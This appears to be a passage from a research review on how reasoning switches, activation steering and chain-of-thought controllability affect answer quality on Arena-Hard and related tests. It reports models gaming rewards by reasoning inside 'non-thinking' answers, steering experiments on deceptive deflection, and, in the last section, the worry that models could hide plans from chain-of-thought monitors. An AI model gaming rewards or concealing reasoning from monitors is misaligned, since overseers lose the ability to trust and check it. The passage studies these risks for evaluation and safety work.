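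2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers improves its reasoning.
3. The model learns from a mixture of examples with and without thinking. A short flag in the user's message selects the mode, and examples without thinking contain an empty thinking section.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task rewards the model for obeying the flag, following instructions, and writing answers that people prefer.

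In some third-stage conversations, the flag changes several times, and the model has to follow the latest one. The finished model can also work with a thinking budget. When its reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts a sentence telling it to answer now. Yang and colleagues did not train this ability separately.

The Qwen3 Technical Report gives scores for Qwen3-32B after each of the last three post-training stages. Two of the tests are internal. ThinkFollow measures whether the model obeys flags, scattered through a conversation, that turn thinking on or off, and LengthCtrl measures how close creative writing comes to a requested length. AIME is a mathematics competition. Where a table cell has two scores, the first is with thinking and the second without.

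| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkFollow | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 / 84.9 | 73.5 / 87.3 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 / 78.4 | 85.0 / 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 / 88.5 | 93.8 / 92.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 / 28.5 | 81.4 / 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 / 31.1 | 65.7 / 31.3 |

The model learned to follow the flag, and its Arena-Hard score rose at both stages. In thinking mode, its scores on competition mathematics and programming fell by 2 to 3 points over the two stages. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened its specialized skills, and they accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

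These results don't show that adding the switch was harmless or that it caused the small losses. The model also learned many other things in Stages 3 and 4, which could have raised its Arena-Hard score enough to hide some damage from the switch. Separating these effects would require another model with the same training data but no switch.

In Stage 4, unlike in the QUBRIC experiments, compliance and open-ended quality improved together. IFEval rose by 6.6 points in thinking mode and Arena-Hard by 4.4. Both probably improved because Yang and colleagues used program-checked rewards as well as rewards for answers that people prefer.

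The finished model controlled length less well in thinking mode. It scored 73.5 on LengthCtrl with thinking and 87.3 without it, so someone who wants a story of exactly 500 words would do better to turn thinking off.

Arena-Hard is fairly insensitive to turning thinking off. Doing so lowered the finished model's AIME score by 50 points but its Arena-Hard score by only one. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard without thinking (96.1) than with it (95.6). The much smaller Qwen3-4B lost 10.4 points, from 76.6 to 66.2, partly because its scores were further from the maximum. Showing that a model is just as good with less thinking also requires difficult mathematics or programming tests.

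### Does the model really stop thinking?

A model given the non-thinking flag can leave its thinking section empty but still reason at length in its answer. Researchers call this thinking leakage. When this happens, the control has failed, but the claim that it keeps answer quality looks stronger because the "non-thinking" answers still benefit from thinking.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared three versions of one base model, each trained on 80,000 examples. One learned only to think, one learned only to answer directly, and the hybrid learned both. In thinking mode, the hybrid did about as well as the thinking-only model. With thinking off, it was more accurate than the direct-answer model but wrote much longer answers. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also found that released hybrid models gave longer non-thinking answers than an ordinary model, and that these answers still contained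 words typical of reasoning.

Further training can make leakage worse. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) reviews earlier attempts to improve the non-thinking mode. In one, Gan and colleagues found that models earned the higher reward for non-thinking answers while still reasoning in the text. Some researchers limited the length of non-thinking answers to prevent this. Another project set no such limit, and its answers in the two modes were almost equally long.

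*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also examines the model's weights and internal activations. It concludes that much of the improvement from training in non-thinking mode comes from leakage, so higher accuracy in that mode doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned anything new.

Turning thinking off lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME score by 50 points, so leakage can't be complete. But leakage may partly explain why the gap on Arena-Hard is small. The description of ThinkFollow doesn't include how it scores answers that contain reasoning outside the thinking section, so a score of 98.9 doesn't prove that the model switches modes without leakage. Reporting answer length in each mode and counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" would help.

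At least one later model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, has no thinking switch, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). NVIDIA has instead added more settings. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) can run with thinking off, medium or regular, with an optional budget for the last two. About 4% of its reinforcement learning prompts used the medium setting, with rewards that depended on length. NVIDIA reports a preliminary Chatbot Arena rating for the model, which has the advantage of coming from human votes, but one rating per model can't show whether quality holds up in every mode.

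### The results on one scale

A one-point drop in score reflects a larger decline in performance at 93% than at 50%, so the raw changes in these studies are hard to compare. The last column below uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how often the controlled model would beat its comparison model directly, with 50% meaning no change. All v2.0 scores are for hard prompts, and they are without style control where a study reports scores both with and without it.

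| Controlled model and comparison | Control result | Version, baseline and judge | Arena-Hard scores | Estimated direct win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QGLAS against quality-only training, Qwen3-4B | 25% fewer tokens | v2.0, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 | 20.4 and 21.0 | 49% |
| GRLC against quality-only training, Qwen3-4B | 24% fewer tokens | v2.0, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 | 20.1 and 21.0 | 49% |
| GR³ against quality-only training, Qwen3-4B | 26% fewer tokens | v2.0, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 | 17.1 and 21.0 | 44% |
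| GR³ against ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B | 42% fewer tokens | Probably v0.1 | 85.9 and 85.8 | 50% |
| GR³ against ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B | 50% fewer tokens | Probably v0.1 | 92.8 and 90.6 | 57% |
| Program-checked constraints against starting model, Qwen2.5-32B | IFEval up 5.4 | v2.0, probably not the standard setup | 63.8 and 71.0 | 42% |
| QUBRIC against starting model, Qwen2.5-32B | IFEval down 1.7 | v2.0, probably not the standard setup | 76.5 and 71.0 | 57% |
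| Thinking off against thinking on, Qwen3-32B | ThinkFollow 98.9 | Probably v0.1 | 92.8 and 93.8 | 46% |

Only the results for QGLAS and quality-only training have intervals, and those are for the length-adjusted scores. The estimates are also rough and may understate some of the true differences, since direct tests of QGLAS against GR³ and GRLC showed larger gaps than this calculation predicts.

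Even so, the thinking-mode loss is relatively larger on the common scale. Qwen3-32B's one-point loss corresponds to winning about 46% of direct comparisons, half the effect of the 7-point loss from program-checked constraints.

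## How are steering and control of written reasoning tested for side effects?

Researchers who steer a model's internal activations usually check for side effects with multiple-choice exams and fairly simple open-ended requests. They seldom use Arena-Hard. Their results show that strong steering often damages abilities unrelated to its target, and that LLM judges can miss much of the damage. Control of a model's written reasoning has to be tested separately, because Arena-Hard's judge is given only the final answer.

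### How activation steering works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing its weights.

Suppose a researcher wants to shorten a model's answers by steering instead of retraining. They run the model on a few hundred questions, once with a short answer and once with a long one, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. The average difference over the $N$ questions is a direction that separates short answers from long ones:

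$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{short}}-h_i^{\text{long}}\right)$$

When the model later answers a new question, the software adds this direction to each token's activations, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. If the direction is (2, 0, −1) and a token's activations are (1, 3, 2), adding the direction at strength 1 gives (3, 3, 1), and adding it at strength 10 gives (21, 3, −8). The later layers were trained on activations in a normal range, so values this extreme can make the model produce repetition or nonsense.

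Moderate steering strengths can also make answers worse. The short answers in the examples may have contained fewer warnings or less code, and the steering direction would then include those differences too. The software also steers every token equally, including tokens unrelated to length.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) show in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt works more selectively. They measured how much an instruction to flatter the user changed a small Llama model's activations at each token, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others.

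Unlike retraining, steering has no effect when it is off, because users then get the original model. The quality claim is therefore about the model's answers while steering is on, especially its answers to requests unrelated to the steering target.

### Steering toward honesty and compassion

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could keep a model honest when its instructions told it to deceive. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B. In each of 50 training scenarios, the model had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. One version of the instructions told the model to report truthfully, and the other told it to deflect. The researchers derived a steering direction for honesty from the honest and dishonest answers. They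 derived a second direction, from dismissive to compassionate, from replies to people in distress.

A simple classifier also found a boundary between honest and dishonest activations. This allowed Herbster and colleagues to compare three methods:

- Uniform steering adds the same amount to every token.
- Target steering changes only tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary and moves them all to one fixed position on the honest side.
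- Mirror steering also changes only those tokens, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

Mirror steering moves a token by $2\alpha(m-p)$, where $p$ is the token's position along the direction, $m$ is the boundary, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With the boundary at 10 and a strength of 1, a token at 4 moves to 16 and a token at 9 moves to 11, while a token at 12, already past the boundary, stays where it is.

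The table shows the results at the settings the researchers selected. An LLM judge rated honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge exam.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
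| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Target steering made the model much more honest but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, probably because of where ordinary text falls on the honesty scale. A chemistry question is neither honest nor dishonest, but this model's activations for such questions were near the boundary or on the dishonest side, so target steering adjusted tokens that needed no correction. The same method did less damage with the compassion direction.

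Mirror steering preserved the most knowledge but improved honesty the least, so part of its advantage may come from steering less. A fairer comparison would tune all three methods to the same honesty score and compare their MMLU scores.

Herbster and colleagues also used MT-Bench, whose 80 questions each have a follow-up, and AlpacaEval. For AlpacaEval, the judge compared the steered model's answers directly with the unsteered model's. Uniform steering lowered the results on all three tests. Target steering lowered them for honesty but not for compassion. Mirror steering preserved the results best.

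The researchers chose their settings partly by having a judge rate each answer's fluency, structure and grammar. This rating was 87 under target steering for honesty, compared with 95 for the model with honest instructions and no steering. That drop looks small next to the 16-point loss on MMLU, because a model can write well-formed sentences and still get many more questions wrong.

The loss also affects how to interpret the control results. In one experiment, copies of the model played Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors lie to the other players. Using target steering to make the impostors more honest raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%, while mirror steering raised it to 80%. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty because neither method measurably reduced capability. But target steering had reduced capability on this model, so some of the impostors' extra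 defeats may reflect worse play.

Other damage appeared only in long conversations. With uniform compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. This would not show up on Arena-Hard because its prompts have only one turn.

### Is steering better than a prompt?

A developer who wants a different style can also ask for it in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. The methods included many kinds of steering, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of retraining. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to AlpacaEval prompts, and the full set had 500 concepts.

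GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2. Yang and colleagues then measured 11 possible side effects. These included losses in relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, as well as changes in social bias and in how often the model obeyed harmful requests. They scaled each loss from 0 to 1 and averaged the losses.

No steering method both expressed the concept more strongly than the better prompting method and caused less harm. A-PSR, a method by Heyman and Vandeputte that imitates prompting by adjusting the steering strength for each token, came closest. On the larger Gemma model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points, more than prompting did, but its average side effect of 0.12 was also larger. Heyman and Vandeputte had found in their own tests that such methods compared well with prompting, so the result depends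 on which side effects a study counts.

An average can also hide a serious loss. A method that lost 0.66 on mathematics and nothing elsewhere would have an average side effect of only 0.06, half of A-PSR's. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to check whether their result depended on equal weighting. The finding that no method beat prompting on both measures held in more than 99.8% of the sets. That share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one when the weights were concentrated on a few side effects.

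The table gives results for the smaller model on 50 concepts. DiffMean, the simple method described above, adds an average difference to every token. LoRA is a form of retraining that takes little compute. The losses are on the same two-point scale as the concept rating. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
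|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

DiffMean expressed the concept about as well in other languages as in English, but its losses were more than twice as large in those languages. An English-only side-effect test would not have detected much of this increase.

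Some of the lost relevance was part of the task, because the template behind the steering prompts called for the concept even where it "doesn't directly answer the question". The loss might be much smaller if a developer wanted, for example, a friendlier tone. The relevance rating was also lenient. The judge was told to consider only the topic and ignore how informative the answer was, so an answer that was on topic but wrong could get full marks.

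*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that prompting beat the steering methods it tested at following instructions, on all three models. The benchmark includes tasks in which the model has to decide whether to use a tool, ask for missing information or decline. With one steering method, Qwen3-8B made the right first decision slightly more often than with prompting (42.0% against 40.5%), but it succeeded in the follow-up less often (16.25% against 24.5%). Cai and colleagues point out that a test of the first turn alone would have missed this.

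### How much steering fits within a fixed loss?

Stronger steering usually means more control and more damage, so a result at one strength is weak evidence about a method. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strongest setting that kept lost accuracy within a fixed limit. The study covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, such as flattery, refusal, making things up and accepting shutdown. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gave 56 combinations.

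For each combination, the procedure was as follows:

1. Compute the average-difference direction at every layer and choose the layer where steering changes the behavior most.
2. Try several strengths at that layer, and measure accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday common sense).
3. Discard any strength for which the 95% interval on any of the three tests includes a loss larger than the limit.
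4. Choose the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behavior. If none qualifies, leave steering off.
5. Without changing anything, test the setting again on new questions.

The limit works like a non-inferiority margin. A setting passed the final test if it still changed the behavior and stayed within the limit on all three exams.

| Maximum loss | Combinations with a usable setting | Settings that survived the final test |
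|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behavior on new questions, but only 9 met the accuracy limit again. Some of the other 15 may have failed by chance. With 1,500 questions, if steering changed the outcome of only 4% of them, equally in both directions, the interval would extend about 1 point on each side. A harmless setting would then fail a single exam about half the time. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to such noise.

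The second test is valuable because a search over many steering strengths tends to select some that passed the first test by luck, and new questions expose them. The same risk arises when a researcher picks a strength by its Arena-Hard win rate.

Settings chosen to stay within the 3-point limit on three exams still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 10.24 points on average. Each setting was tested on only 64 GSM8K problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average is hard to dismiss. The three exams are multiple choice, while a GSM8K solution takes several steps, and an early mistake can ruin the rest.

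The control itself also worked less well in free text. Raj had an LLM judge rate the steered behavior from 0 to 4 in answers to 24 prompts per behavior. Flattery changed as intended, with an average score of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steered up. But the average score for made-up content rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether the model was steered toward it or away from it.

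In 12 of 288 groups of matched answers, at least one answer reached the 4,096-token limit without ending. Raj removed those groups before judging. Removing them is reasonable for measuring flattery, but it would be a serious mistake in a test of quality, because an endless answer is one of the worst side effects steering can have. An Arena-Hard run should count such an answer as a loss. The judge rated only the target behavior, so the results don't show how good the free-text answers were otherwise.

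### What would Arena-Hard add?

Few steering studies seem to report Arena-Hard results. The usual open-ended test is AlpacaEval, which has simpler requests, and many studies don't test open-ended quality. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), for example, checks general ability with MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and TriviaQA (a set of factual questions). It finds little difference between ordinary steering and a corrected version, but that comparison doesn't measure how much ordinary steering had already reduced the model's ability.

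Testing on Arena-Hard's prompts would add long answers to difficult requests. Yang and colleagues stopped each AlpacaEval answer after 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, but answers to Arena-Hard's prompts often run to several hundred tokens. A steered model that starts to repeat itself after 300 tokens could get a perfect score on the shorter test and lose badly on Arena-Hard.

The harder prompts also require several parts of an answer to fit together. In the invented request to stop two customers from booking the same seat, the fix has to work without taking the site offline. A steered model might still answer a multiple-choice question about database locks correctly, but propose a step halfway through its written answer that takes the site down. A judge could notice that mistake, but it wouldn't show up in an exam that records only one letter per question.

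The test would be fairly easy to run because the steered and unsteered models have the same weights. A researcher only needs to generate answers with steering on and off and have the judge compare them directly. Repeating this at several steering strengths would show where quality starts to fall. The researcher would also need to account for answer length, because many judges favor longer answers. In Herbster and colleagues' experiments, strong uniform steering toward compassion increased the average reply from about 360 to 1,000 tokens.

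A result in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) shows that tests with fixed answers would still be necessary. Kang and Kim studied PASTA, a steering method that makes a model focus on its instructions by reducing the weight it gives to the rest of the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B had to solve school mathematics problems and present the answers in a required format.

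| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, published settings | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, tuned settings | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| Kang and Kim's method | 99.1% | 86.9% |

Even with tuned settings, PASTA raised the format score by 20 points but lowered the score for correct answers by 20. In a separate check, apparently on IFEval's prompts, GPT-4o mini rated text quality from 1 to 5, and the tuned version's rating fell only from 4.39 to 4.24. The two results come from different prompts, and mathematics may be unusually easy to disrupt. But a researcher who saw only the quality ratings would have had little reason to suspect such a large loss of accuracy. Arena-Hard's judge could also miss some of these errors.

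The tuned settings were the ones that scored best on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) describes a risk of choosing the steering strength this way. If an instruction asks for several sections, the program checks that the sections exist but not that they contain anything useful. The search therefore sometimes selected a strength that satisfied the program but made the model repeat itself.

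Kang and Kim's own method avoids most of the damage by checking every token. It accepts the steered model's choice only if the unsteered model gives that token at least half the probability of its most likely token. For example, if the unsteered model's most likely token has a probability of 40%, the steered choice needs at least 20%. If the choice fails this check, the software steers fewer layers and tries again. But on these mathematics problems, putting a few worked examples in the prompt did just as well without any steering.

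Arena-Hard and the academic exams would not detect some side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* also reports that steering made models easier to trick into obeying harmful requests, across all the attack types tested. Arena-Hard's selection process removed offensive prompts, so its win rate does not measure this risk.

### Control of written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can monitor a model by having a person or another model read this text for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a task. A model that could shape its reasoning at will could leave those signs out, so researchers hope to find that models cannot control their reasoning, even though they want models to control length and format.

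OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduces CoT-Control, a public set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures how well models can control their written reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, write only in lower-case letters, or add a given word to every sentence. Following the instruction only in the final answer doesn't count.

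The problems come from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of problem |
|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Very difficult questions from many academic fields |
| BFCL | Choosing and calling software tools |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software projects |

All five benchmarks have reference answers or tests, so a researcher can also check whether the model still solves the problem when it is given an instruction about its reasoning. None of them is an open-ended chat benchmark like Arena-Hard.

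The score is the share of reasoning texts that comply with the instruction. OpenAI tested 13 models, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models generally interpreted the instruction correctly. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking it, but they continued to do so.

These results are reassuring about the models tested, but the evidence is indirect. A model that is bad at avoiding a word when a user asks could be better at hiding a plan. OpenAI describes the tasks as a practical stand-in for the real concern and says they may underestimate or overestimate the ability. The tested models also predate GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI planned to publish this measure routinely, so newer models may score differently.

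Arena-Hard can't replace such a test. Its judge receives the user's prompt and two final answers, without the reasoning behind them. Suppose two versions of a model give identical answers, but one writes reasoning that a monitor can follow and the other writes reasoning that leaves out the important steps. Their win rates would be the same, apart from the judge's inconsistency.

This matters even for methods that aren't meant to change the reasoning. If a researcher retrains a reasoning model to halve the length of its answers on request, the training may also shorten or garble its chain of thought. An unchanged Arena-Hard score would show only that the quality of the answers hadn't dropped. To check the reasoning, the researcher could run CoT-Control on the model before and after retraining. A higher score afterward would be a warning sign that the model had become better at controlling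 its reasoning. A low score wouldn't be enough to rule out harm, because reasoning can become hard to read without the model controlling it, so the researcher would also need to test whether a monitor still catches known problems in the reasoning as often as before.
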